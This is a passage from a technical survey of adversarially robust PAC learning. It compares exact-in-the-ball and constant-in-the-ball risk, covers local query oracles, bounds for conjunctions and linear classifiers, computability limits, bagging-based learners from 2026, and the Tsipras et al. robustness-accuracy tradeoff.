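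Concentration of measure would suggest the exponent ρ²/n. Under the uniform distribution, ρ flips are enough to move roughly half of all inputs into any region with probability of about e^(−2ρ²/n), whatever its shape, and a learner needs about e^(2ρ²/n) examples to get even one from such a region. The bound is therefore more general than the one for conjunctions, but much weaker at small budgets. With n = 10,000 and a budget of 100, ρ²/n is only 1, so the bound is almost trivial, while the bound for conjunctions already shows that 5 × 10^59 examples are not enough. A conjunction is far easier to reach than the worst-placed region of the same probability, and the 2022 proof uses this fact.

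More recent work on efficient robust learning has concentrated on prediction-change risk. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, limit this risk at distance r for real-valued inputs and call it "boundary volume". Their algorithm learns linear classifiers even when no classifier fits the data perfectly, and its hypothesis has nearly the lowest possible error and a boundary volume of at most a constant times r + ε. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a class of functions with a parameter K, where the boundary volume is at most a constant times Kr.

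These results do have a consequence for R^E. If h and c agree at x and neither of them changes within distance r of x, they agree throughout the ball. So

R^E ≤ ordinary error + boundary volume of h + boundary volume of c.

A linear target has a boundary volume proportional to r under the distributions that Lange and Vasilyan consider. If the target makes no errors on the data, their hypothesis therefore has an R^E of at most a constant times r + ε. This bound is useful when the adversary's changes are small compared with the spread of the data. But it never falls below a multiple of r, however many examples the learner has. The goal of learning for R^E directly is to bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero at a fixed budget.

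## Linear classifiers and learners that may ask about nearby points

A learner can't work out its own exact-in-the-ball error from a labelled sample, because the sample lacks the true labels of the other strings in each ball. An ordinary PAC learner can estimate its ordinary error by testing a hypothesis on fresh random examples. The missing labels are why, as shown earlier, distribution-free learning fails under R^E and conjunctions need exponentially more examples as the adversary's budget grows. An obvious remedy is to let the learner ask for the labels of points near its sample.

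*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* studies two kinds of question, each limited to a query radius λ.

- In a local membership query, the learner picks a string z within distance λ of some example and receives c(z). Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade introduced these queries in 2013, after critics had objected that unrestricted queries can land on meaningless inputs.
- In a local equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis h together with an example x. It receives either confirmation that h and c agree throughout the ball of radius λ around x, or a string in that ball on which they differ.

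Theorists call the source of the answers an oracle and assume it is always right. The second kind of query is an ordinary equivalence query when λ = n. When λ = ρ, its answer shows whether x counts towards R^E.

A learner aiming for low R^C needs no membership queries, because the sample already supplies every label R^C uses. Searching the ball may still take too long, so in 2021 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro assumed a "perfect attack oracle", which returns a z in the ball with h(z) ≠ c(x) whenever one exists. If the learner knows which changes the adversary can make, this oracle saves computing time but adds no information about c.

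### Asking for one label at a time

Local membership queries do not remove the exponential dependence on ρ for conjunctions under the uniform distribution. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* proves that 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries together are not enough.

The proof uses conjunctions that may require a bit to be 0 as well as 1. With ρ = 10 and 20 fixed positions, about a million conjunctions (2^20) test exactly those positions, and every string satisfies exactly one of them. A label of 0, from an example or a query, therefore eliminates one candidate in a million. The proof adds a second block of 20 positions with another million candidates, picks one conjunction from each block at random, and chooses the target between them by a coin flip. By this count, even after 393,000 labels from examples and queries combined, at least a quarter of the pairs would give label 0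 to everything the learner has seen. The two conjunctions in such a pair have an R^E of 83% to each other, so by the triangle inequality the learner's expected risk is still at least 10%.

This argument does not depend on the radius λ, because a query anywhere on the hypercube eliminates just one candidate per block. The bound also applies to decision lists and linear classifiers, because both classes include the conjunctions.

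It does not cover monotone conjunctions, because each set of positions has only one monotone conjunction. A learner that may query any string can find a monotone conjunction exactly with n queries, as Gourdeau and colleagues point out. It starts from the string of all ones, which satisfies every monotone conjunction, and clears one bit at a time; the label changes exactly when the target requires that bit. But the string of all ones is about n/2 flips from a typical random input, so these queries aren't local when λ is small. Whether local membership queries help with monotone conjunctions is open.

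Singletons, the functions that output 1 on exactly one string, are an even simpler class that shows how much stronger equivalence queries are than membership queries. Suppose n = 100, the budget is 3, and the only data point is a string x with label 0. The target's one positive string could be any of the other 166,750 strings in the ball. A learner with membership queries has to try them one by one, while a single local equivalence query with the constant 0 returns the right one. Gourdeau proves that polynomially many membership queries are not enough for this class, at any radius, once the budget grows with n. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) draws the same contrast for formal languages, which finitely many membership labels generally fail to identify.

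### A query radius smaller than the budget

Local equivalence queries also fail if λ is smaller than ρ. Suppose every form the car-hire firm has on file is blank, the adversary can tick three boxes, and the oracle compares rules only on forms with up to two ticks. One candidate for the correct rule requires boxes 1 to 3, and another requires boxes 1 to 4. Both refuse every form with at most two ticks, so the oracle gives the same answers whichever is correct. But the rules disagree on the form with boxes 1 to 3 ticked, which the adversary can produce from a blank one, so each rule has an R^E of 1 against the other. If the correct rule is chosen at random from the two, any learner has an expected risk of at least 1/2, however many examples and queries it uses.

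The argument extends to any class with two functions that agree throughout some ball of radius λ but not everywhere. If the centre of that ball moves one flip at a time towards a point where the functions disagree, it must at some stage be exactly λ + 1 flips from the nearest such point. The learner fails on a distribution that puts all the data at that centre. The argument does not apply to parities, because any two of them disagree within one flip of every string.

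A radius larger than the budget can be harmful too. Gourdeau describes a case in which it greatly increases the number of queries.

### The learning loop when the radius equals the budget

With λ = ρ, distribution-free learning becomes possible. The learner runs a loop:

1. Draw m random examples and choose a starting hypothesis h.
2. Submit h to the oracle with each example in turn.
3. If the oracle returns a counterexample z, the true label of z is the opposite of h(z), because there are only two labels. Use z and its label to update h, and go back to step 2.
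4. Stop when the same h has passed at every example.

The result is a hypothesis with no exact-in-the-ball errors on the sample. This is a form of robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses the hypothesis with the fewest robust errors on the training data. In the example with two dictators and a copied bit, the learner might submit x_1 when the target is x_2. The first counterexample is then a string whose first two bits differ, which rules out x_1 and leaves only x_2.

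The number of examples follows from a short calculation. A hypothesis with R^E above ε passes at all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If the learner chooses from a finite set H, the chance that any such hypothesis passes is at most δ when

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 7,232 examples at every budget.

Infinite classes need a different measure of richness, the VC dimension of the robust loss. For each pair of a target c and a hypothesis h, take the set of inputs whose ball contains a disagreement between them. The measure is the VC dimension of the collection of all these sets. If it equals d_ρ, the number of examples required is at most a constant times

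(d_ρ ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

At ρ = n, the only such sets are the empty set, when h = c, and the entire hypercube. One example is then enough, but each query about it is a full equivalence query, and the learner may need many.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* uses online learning to bound the number of queries. An online learner sees inputs one at a time, predicts each label and then learns the true one. Its mistake bound M is the most errors it can make on any sequence labelled by some function in the class. The smallest possible M is the Littlestone dimension of the class. In the loop, every counterexample is a mistake, and the learner makes at most m queries before it either finds another mistake or stops, so it makes about m × M queries in total.

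The total is much smaller for conjunctions. FIND-S errs only by rejecting strings that the target accepts, so each counterexample removes at least one requirement. Each removal shrinks the set of errors, so the learner never has to recheck an example that has passed. For monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, the learner needs at most 7,232 + 100 queries. With a budget of ten, 5.9 billion random examples alone were too few for the same accuracy.

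Gourdeau also proves that, for conjunctions with a budget of at least 2, there is a distribution on which every learner must make, on average, a number of queries at least proportional to n.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The table gives the bounds for such classifiers, up to constant factors and without the terms in ln(1/δ). In each row, m is the number of examples in that row.

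| Inputs | Examples (m) | Local equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bit strings, integer weights of total size W | (n + min(n, W) log(n + W)) / ε | m W² log n |
| Real numbers, unlimited precision | n³/ε | no finite bound |
| Real numbers within distance B of the origin, precision τ | n³/ε | m B²/τ² |

On bit strings, W is the largest allowed sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. A conjunction of k bits has k weights of 1 and a threshold of k, so it needs W = 2k. The learner is Winnow, an online algorithm that multiplies weights up or down after each mistake and makes at most about W² log n mistakes. Neither bound depends on ρ or on the distribution, but the number of queries is polynomial only if W is.

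On real-valued inputs, the sample bound comes from rewriting the statement "some point within distance ρ of x lies where the two classifiers disagree" as a combination of polynomial inequalities in x and the weights. The number of inequalities is exponential in n², but the VC dimension grows only with the number of weights times the logarithm of the number of inequalities, which gives n³. For R^C, Cullina and colleagues had obtained a bound linear in n when the data are robustly realizable.

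The number of queries a learner may need has no limit, even in one dimension. Suppose the target c outputs 1 for every number above some threshold, and the threshold lies in the ball around an example. If the threshold of the learner's hypothesis h is off by even a millionth, h and c differ somewhere in the ball, so the example still counts as an error under R^E. The oracle can return such a point every time, and each answer only narrows the range in which the threshold may lie. Gourdeau proves that for some distributions the expected number of queries is infinite for every learner.

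A gap between the data and the boundary doesn't prevent this. The first version of the 2022 paper wrongly claimed a finite bound for data at some minimum distance from the boundary. The erratum disproves that claim with two inputs, −1 and 1, a true threshold at 0 and a budget of 3/2. Both inputs are one unit from the threshold, but their balls overlap between −1/2 and 1/2, and the oracle can return endless counterexamples there. The bound holds if every point in the balls, not just the data, is at least some minimum distance from the boundary. In that case the true label never changes within a ball, so R^E and R^C coincide.

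### Adversaries with limited precision

An endless series of counterexamples needs numbers with ever more digits, but real adversaries and computers have limited precision. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* therefore defines an adversary of precision τ. It may use a point z only if the ball of radius τ around z lies inside the perturbation ball, and h and c are constant with opposite values throughout that smaller ball.

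This restores a finite bound on the number of mistakes. For thresholds between 0 and B and a precision of τ, the best learner makes at most log₂(B/τ) − 1 mistakes, rounded down. With B = 1, that is 8 mistakes at a precision of one thousandth and 18 at one millionth. For linear classifiers in n dimensions, the Perceptron algorithm, which adds each misclassified point to its weights or subtracts it from them, makes at most B²/τ² mistakes, which is a million when B = 1 and τ is one thousandth.

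The guarantee is also weaker, because a hypothesis that passes every query may still be wrong in regions too thin to hold a ball of radius τ. Few people would worry about those regions for a linear classifier whose boundary is almost right. For parities, however, the restriction makes the problem trivial. Every non-constant parity takes both values in every Hamming ball of radius 1, so an adversary with τ = 1 has no valid counterexample against any such target, and only ordinary errors count.

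### Who could answer the queries

People can answer a local membership query if the altered image or form still makes sense to them. A local equivalence query isn't realistic for them because, on 100 bits with a budget of 3, it means comparing h with the truth on 166,751 strings.

A computer can make that comparison if the true rule c is itself a program. A car-hire firm whose official rule runs on a slow old system could check a faster learned rule against it, form by form. An engineer with a reliable simulator could do the same. Researchers have also used membership and equivalence queries to extract simple automata from recurrent neural networks. In that case c is the network, which they can run as often as they like. In all these cases c can already be run, and the learner's task is to find a faster or more readable version of it.

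Users of a deployed system are another source of counterexamples. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) model the cycle in which a company releases a system, users flag its errors and the company updates it. They find the usual worst-case analysis too pessimistic. If the target is a singleton among n points and the learner must propose singletons, a hostile source can force n − 1 rounds by returning the learner's own wrong guess each time. A source that chooses at random between the two points where the guess and the target disagree reveals the target half the time. More generally, they consider sources that would return the same counterexample if the hypothesis h and the target c swapped roles. With such sources, the average number of rounds needed to learn a finite class is proportional to its Littlestone dimension.

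Their analysis covers the whole input space rather than individual balls, but it suggests that the m × M bound is also pessimistic when nobody chooses counterexamples to hinder the learner. User feedback has a different limitation. It can't provide the confirmation the loop needs that h is right throughout a ball, because a lack of complaints shows only that nobody has reported an error yet.

Adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data, is an imperfect substitute for the oracle. An attack that finds a string on which h and c differ gives the learner a real counterexample, but the ball may still contain one even if the attack finds nothing.

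Standard adversarial training aims at the constant-in-the-ball risk. It searches for a point z near x with h(z) ≠ c(x) and trains h to output c(x) there, even if the true label of z is different. Training for the exact-in-the-ball risk R^E requires the true label c(z) of every attacked input z.

### What a program can compute

Even with membership queries, a program may be unable to evaluate either loss when the ball contains infinitely many points. For inputs with rational coordinates, it can test the points one after another. It will eventually find a failure if one exists but may otherwise run forever, as Gourdeau and colleagues note. Linear classifiers avoid this difficulty under R^C, because h changes inside the ball only if its boundary is within distance ρ of x, and a simple formula gives that distance.

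Such problems can make learning itself impossible for a program, even under R^C, which needs no extra labels. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that learning under R^C takes no more examples than ordinary PAC learning, up to constant factors, so the obstacle is not a lack of data. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) require the learner and its hypotheses to be programs that always finish. They construct a class that a program can learn in the ordinary sense, and that a proper learner can learn robustly if it need not be a program. No program can learn this class robustly and properly, even when the data are robustly realizable. They construct a second class that even improper programs cannot learn robustly when the data need not be robustly realizable.

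Even when a learner can compute the robust loss of each hypothesis, it may be unable to decide whether a robust hypothesis exists. One example uses inputs (i, k), where i is the number of a computer program and k is a number of steps. The adversary can change (i, 0) into (i, k) if program i is still running after k steps. Each hypothesis picks one program i and a limit j, and outputs 1 on (i, 0), (i, 1), …, (i, j) and 0 elsewhere. Checking any one hypothesis only requires running program i for a limited number of steps. But if the sample contains (i, 0) with label 1, a robust hypothesis needs a j large enough to cover every input that the adversary can reach. Such a j exists if and only if program i eventually stops. Deciding whether a robust hypothesis exists therefore means solving the halting problem, which no program can do in general.

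When a robust hypothesis exists, a program can find it by trying the hypotheses in order. The difficulty with RERM therefore arises only when the data may not be robustly realizable. In ordinary learning, *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) links whether a program can learn properly with a computable sample size to whether a program can minimise errors on a sample. Many robust learning methods, including the one by Montasser from 2026, assume an RERM procedure, but for some classes no such program exists. But Gourdeau and colleagues give a class whose robust loss isn't computable and which a program can still learn by using only some of the hypotheses. All these examples need infinitely many possible inputs, so they don't apply to images of a fixed size, where the practical limit is time.

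### When ordinary learning is already hard

Computation time can seriously limit robust learning under both definitions. The proof by Gourdeau and colleagues uses their construction with 2k + 1 copies of every bit and the true label at the end. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn these strings robustly against k flips. An ordinary learner could then encode its own labelled examples this way and run the algorithm to get a hypothesis h′. To classify a new x, it would copy the bits in the same way and put a random bit at the end in place of the unknown label. The result is at most one flip from the correct encoding, so h′ would nearly always classify it correctly. The original problem would then be efficiently learnable, which contradicts the assumption that it is not.

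Neither risk requires much data here. For a class C of original targets, about (ln |C| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for any k. The repeated copies make the strings long (2,101 bits for n = 100 and k = 10), but an error-correcting code can serve the same purpose with fewer than 200 bits.

Queries don't remove this barrier. If the original problem is hard even with membership queries, so is the robust version. When k is fixed, local equivalence queries with radius k don't help either. The ordinary learner knows the label of each encoded example and that this label holds throughout the ball, so it can answer such a query itself by running h′ on every string in the ball. The number of these strings is polynomial in n.

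## Classes of finite VC dimension with separated labels: where constant-in-the-ball learning succeeds

Under R^C, a learner with only random examples can succeed for every class of finite VC dimension d, as long as the data are robustly realizable, meaning that some hypothesis in the class has R^C = 0. Two papers from 2026 prove that this takes no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Under R^E, such a learner cannot succeed for every distribution unless the class is trivial.

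### Room for a boundary

Suppose the inputs are points on a line. Those at 1 and 2 have label 0, those at 6 and 7 have label 1, all four are equally common, and the adversary can shift an input by up to 1. Together, the inputs with label 0 can reach any position from 0 to 3, and those with label 1 can reach any position from 5 to 8, which leaves a gap between 3 and 5. Suppose also that the class consists of thresholds, which output 1 from some position upwards. Any threshold between 3 and 5 has R^C = 0, so the data are robustly realizable.

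Parities and conjunctions had a high R^C even when the hypothesis was the target itself, because their output changed inside the balls. If the true threshold on the ruler is at 4, the target's output changes only in the empty space, so the target has R^C = 0 as well as R^E = 0. Minimising R^C therefore no longer favours a constant function over the target.

Separated data do not guarantee this. If the true threshold is at 2.5, the adversary can move the input at 2 to 2.7, where the target outputs 1, so the target's R^C is 1/4. The threshold at 4 still has R^C = 0, but its R^E is 1/4 because it outputs 0 at 2.7. Gourdeau draws a similar case in the plane, where the target cuts through the balls and a hypothesis passes between them.

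Robust realizability also depends on the budget and the class. At a budget of 2, the bars meet at 4, so every classifier fails on the input at 2 or the input at 6. If we added inputs at 11 and 12 with label 0, the labels would still be separated at a budget of 1, but no single threshold would fit them.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

In ordinary learning, a proper learner can do well by choosing any hypothesis in the class that makes no errors on the sample, once the sample is large compared with d. The natural counterpart under R^C is RERM, which minimises robust errors on the sample. Adversarial training approximates RERM. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that RERM and every other proper learner can fail at any sample size, even when d = 1 and the data are robustly realizable.

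The construction starts with, say, 3,000 inputs whose balls do not overlap. Each hypothesis outputs 1 everywhere except at one hidden point in each of 1,000 balls, where it outputs 0. The class contains one hypothesis for every choice of 1,000 balls, and no two hypotheses share a hidden point.

This class has VC dimension 1. To label two points in all four ways, it would need a hypothesis that outputs 0 at both. But then no other hypothesis would output 0 at either point, so none could output 0 at one and 1 at the other.

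Now suppose the data consist of 2,000 of the inputs, picked at random, which occur equally often and all have label 1. One hypothesis has its hidden points in exactly the other 1,000 balls, so its R^C is 0. A proper learner that sees 1,000 examples can rule out every hypothesis with a hidden point near one of them. But each remaining hypothesis has 1,000 hidden points near unseen inputs, and the learner cannot tell which of those inputs occur in the data. Even if its examples are all different, 2,000 inputs remain unseen, and half of them occur in the data. On average, 500 of the chosen hypothesis's hidden points are then near inputs that occur in the data, so its average R^C is 500/2,000, or 1/4.

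More examples would solve this particular problem, but the construction works for any sample size. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro combine infinitely many such classes into one that still has VC dimension 1, but for which no finite number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

An improper learner can simply output the constant 1, which has R^C = 0 but is not in the class. A majority vote over any three of the hypotheses is also the constant 1, since at most one of them outputs 0 at any point. Each hypothesis has many weak points, but they are in different places, so an adversary who can fool any one hypothesis can't fool most of them with the same altered input.

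The failure also depends on balls with an unlimited number of points. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, cited by Montasser, show that if the adversary can turn each input into at most k others, a single call to RERM succeeds with about (d ln k)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. For 100 bits and a budget of 3, ln k is about 12. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with changes of up to 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to 17 options, so ln k is about 8,700. Montasser and colleagues show that proper learners sometimes need a factor of this order.

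### The 2019 learner

The same 2019 paper gives an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation. The sets of allowed changes need not even be balls, as long as the learner knows them. The learner works as follows:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the sample of a fixed size proportional to d, and keep all the resulting hypotheses.
2. Inflate the sample by adding every point of every training ball, with the label of the ball's centre. Merge points that all the stored hypotheses classify alike, which leaves a finite list.
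3. Apply boosting, which repeatedly picks a stored hypothesis that does well on the points that earlier picks got wrong. Stop when a majority vote of the picks is correct on the whole list.
4. Thin out the vote, keeping only as many hypotheses as are needed for the majority to stay correct.

The vote makes no robust errors on the sample. We can also reconstruct it from a small part of the sample, because each hypothesis in the vote depends on only a few examples. If a few examples determine a rule and the rule is also correct on all the others, its success is unlikely to be due to chance.

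This takes on the order of d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of inputs and functions in the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of functions that can produce every combination of outputs as the input varies. For example, straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3 but a dual VC dimension of 2. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, one for each combination of outputs, but three lines give at most seven of the eight regions needed.

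For linear classifiers, d* is about the same as d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which makes the worst-case bound exponential in d. When d = 10, d* can be 2,047. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro asked whether a linear bound was possible, and Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), still gives the exponential one. The running time is worse, because the learner needs about m^d calls to RERM for m examples, or 10^30 calls when d = 10 and m = 1,000.

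Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for learning under R^C. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, all examples in a robustly realizable dataset must have the same label. The learner then needs only one example to know which constant function to output, even when the class contains every possible function.

### Bagging

In August 2026 Montasser replaced this procedure with a much simpler one. It uses bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, in which a learner trains many hypotheses on random resamples of its data and lets them vote. Given m examples and a confidence parameter δ, the algorithm does the following:

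1. Set the number of votes N to a constant times d* + ln(1/δ).
2. For each vote, choose a random whole number t between m/4 and m − 1.
3. Draw t examples from the first t in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
4. Run RERM on these t examples and store the hypothesis.
5. After N rounds, output the majority vote of the stored hypotheses.

If the data are robustly realizable, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote satisfies

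R^C ≤ C · (d + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbations. To bring R^C below ε, the learner therefore needs a number of examples of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, which is also the best possible rate for ordinary PAC learning. The dual VC dimension affects only the number of votes. The rounds don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, whereas boosting has to proceed one step at a time. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex in developing several of the ideas and proofs.

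### Why the vote generalises

The argument starts with a weaker adversary, who must fix one altered version φ(x) of every input x before training begins. Against this adversary, robust learning is ordinary learning with the inputs φ(x) in place of x, and the VC dimension is still at most d. A hypothesis returned by RERM makes no errors on the altered training inputs, because it is correct throughout the ball around each original training input. For some inputs x, φ(x) may have probability at least θ of fooling the hypothesis that RERM returns from a random sample of m examples. By a known result on ordinary learning, the share of such inputs is at most a constant times d/(θ²m).

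This holds for every choice of φ, including the one that sends each x to the point in its ball that fools the most hypotheses. So for most inputs, no point in the ball fools more than a small fraction of the hypotheses. A real adversary sees the learner's output first and can search the ball for a point that fools a single hypothesis, which is why RERM alone can fail. To defeat a majority vote, the adversary needs one point that fools half of the hypotheses.

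The learner has only one sample, so its training sets overlap heavily. To deal with this, Montasser removes each example i in turn, trains the vote on the rest, and tests it on i. A removed example is in the same position as a fresh one, so the average failure rate over all i gives the expected R^C.

A resample of m − 1 draws from all m examples misses example i with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. Every hypothesis whose resample includes i is correct throughout the ball around i. If the vote trained without i fails at some z in that ball, at least half of the hypotheses trained without i are wrong at z, so at least 18% of all hypotheses are wrong at z. By the result for fixed φ, applied to the sample itself, this can happen for only a fraction of order d/m of the examples.

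This argument concerns an average over samples and a vote over all possible resamples, which are far too many to compute. The random cut-off t turns the average into a guarantee that holds with high probability. The dual VC dimension then ensures that about d* randomly chosen votes closely match the full vote at every input simultaneously.

### The cost in calls to RERM

The number of calls to RERM can't be reduced in general. For every d and every sample size, Montasser constructs classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. Any learner that gets its information about the class only from RERM and makes at most d* − 1 calls has, for at least one of these classes, an R^C above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

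In the proof, the class is so large that RERM is unlikely to return the target. For any other hypotheses it returns, there are two points that have opposite correct labels but get the same output from each hypothesis. If the number of hypotheses is even, half output 1 at both points and half output 0. The learner therefore cannot determine which point should get which label, however it combines the hypotheses. With d* or more hypotheses, such a pair need not exist.

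In ordinary learning, a majority vote over three hypotheses, each trained on separate data, already reaches the optimal rate. Robustness under R^C therefore needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constants, but it can require much more computation. With d = 10, the worst case requires 2,047 calls, each of which may involve solving a hard problem. For linear classifiers, the number of calls grows only in proportion to d.

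### A second proof, and a better bound for imperfect data

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, which appeared in September 2026, slightly after Montasser's paper, independently proves the same bound for robustly realizable data with a different algorithm. Its algorithm, binomial bagging, runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the training examples and takes a vote over the resulting predictors. In practice, the vote can use a random selection of subsets instead, each drawn by keeping every example with probability 1/2.

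The proof is about a page long. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails when it is trained without that example. For each such example, fix a point z_i in its ball where the vote is wrong.

- Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of those produce a hypothesis that is wrong at z_i. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce an error there. A short count then shows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce errors at q/5 or more of the q points.
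- A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of error patterns on q points, at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
- A subset that includes example i never produces an error at z_i. All the subsets behind that pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so.

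Together these give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, and the inequality fails once q exceeds 60d. The expected R^C is therefore at most about 60d/m. With d = 10, about 60,000 examples are enough to bring it below 1%.

The September paper mainly adds a result for data that are not robustly realizable. Let R* be the lowest R^C of any hypothesis in the class. Montasser uses a method from the 2019 paper, in which the learner finds the largest part of the sample that some hypothesis fits robustly, using RERM, and then applies boosting to that part, with bagging as the basic learner. The learned predictor's R^C exceeds R* by at most a constant times √((d ln² m + ln(1/δ))/m). With a million examples, ln² m is about 191, which makes the main term about 14 times larger than it would be without that factor.

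Binomial bagging avoids this factor by changing the voting rule. A simple majority is too crude when even the best hypothesis makes errors, so the learner sets aside a third of the sample and uses it to choose how large a share of the votes an output of 1 requires. The resulting bound is

R^C ≤ R* + C · ( √(R*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m ).

When R* = 0, this reduces to the bound for robustly realizable data. In both cases, the bound matches the lower bounds for ordinary learning up to constants. The table omits constants, terms in δ, and all logarithmic factors except ln² m.

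| Learner | Examples needed when R* = 0 | Excess over R* otherwise | Calls to RERM when R* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | d·d*/ε | √(d·d*/m) | m^d |
| Montasser, August 2026 | d/ε | √(d ln² m/m) | d* |
| *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, September 2026 | d/ε | √(d/m) | m·d* |

These comparisons with ordinary learning concern the worst case over distributions, so robustness can still require more data on a particular distribution. The 2019 paper cites a result by Schmidt and colleagues about two classes that form round clouds in n dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary learning of these classes, whatever the dimension, but robust learning needs at least about √n/log n examples.

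The September paper also shows that a proper learner succeeds for classes with a finite projection number. This is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of hypotheses in the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. For thresholds on a ruler, k = 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is itself a threshold, the middle one. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (k d ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The class with hidden points has no finite k, because the majority vote there is the constant 1 and every member of the class differs from it at points where no other member does.

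Neither 2026 paper reports experiments. In practice, long adversarial training often keeps reducing robust error on the training data while robust error on new data rises. The September paper suggests that bagging adversarially trained networks might help, but adversarial training only approximates RERM, so the theorems do not show whether it would.

### Why the method does not extend to R^E

All three learners rely on label inflation, which gives every point in a training ball the label of its centre. The 2019 learner does this explicitly. The bagging algorithms do it through RERM, which looks for a hypothesis that outputs the centre's label throughout each ball. The inflated labels are correct by definition under R^C, but under R^E they are correct only where the true label stays the same. With the true threshold at 2.5 on the ruler, inflating the example at 2 gives the point 2.7 the label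 0, although its true label is 1. Gourdeau likewise notes that the 2019 learner would need to know labels outside the sample to inflate it under R^E.

The only obstacle to a similar result for exact-in-the-ball risk is that the learner doesn't see the labels c(z) of the other points in each ball. The counting proof requires each hypothesis to be correct throughout the balls of its own training examples, and it works equally well if "correct" means agreement with c(z). A learner generally cannot find such a hypothesis from random examples alone. If it could always find one in the class, for instance with local equivalence queries at a radius equal to the budget, it could take the same vote and get an expected R^E of at most about 60d/m.

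### When the data are not separated

If no hypothesis in the class is robust, the learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best one, and R* may be large. Researchers have to measure whether image data are separated, as the next section describes. For the concept classes in the earlier sections, the data are often not separated.

The dictators are an extreme case. Flipping one bit always changes a dictator's output, so R* = 1 at any budget of 1 or more, for every distribution, and every hypothesis satisfies the bound. For the three-variable conjunction under the uniform distribution, a rule that refuses nearly everyone has a lower R^C than the target, so a learner that gets close to R* may return such a rule.

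R* also depends on the class, and a poorly chosen class can exclude a robust solution. In the earlier example with three copies of one bit, the labels are well separated and the majority vote has R^C = 0, but a guarantee relative to the dictators is worthless. Linear classifiers include the majority vote, so the same data are robustly realizable relative to them. On 100 bits, switching to linear classifiers raises the VC dimension from 6 to 101. By the 60d/m bound, about 606,000 examples are then enough for an expected R^C below 1%.

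## A task where robustness costs accuracy, and definitions that remove the conflict

When the classes overlap, the most accurate classifier can be one of the least robust under R^C. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* where every near-perfect classifier is among the least robust, no matter how much data it was trained on.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

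The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one feature that is usually right and n features that are barely informative:

- x_1 equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- x_2, …, x_{n+1} are independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose y = +1 means spam, x_1 records whether the sender is on a blocklist, and the weak features are word counts. With p = 0.95, n = 10,000 and η = 3/√n = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

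The adversary can change every feature by up to ρ = 2η = 0.06. This is far too little to flip x_1, but subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary error of at most ε has a robust accuracy (1 − R^C) of at most εp/(1 − p). Blocklisted senders account for 95% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and the proof uses the fact that the attack makes their spam look exactly like their clean legitimate mail. A classifier that accepts their legitimate mail must also accept their attacked spam, so its accuracy on that spam equals its error rate on that legitimate mail. The same holds with the labels swapped.

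A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy does best under attack if all its errors fall on inputs with a misleading x_1. These are 5% of inputs, so it errs on 20% of them, and its robust accuracy is 20% of the other 95%, or 19%. For a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 76%.

The Bayes classifier, which by definition has the lowest possible ordinary error, uses all the features. It is 99.95% accurate here, but its robust accuracy is only 0.6%. A rule that uses only x_1 has 95% ordinary and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for slightly larger η, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight and achieves accuracy p on both measures.

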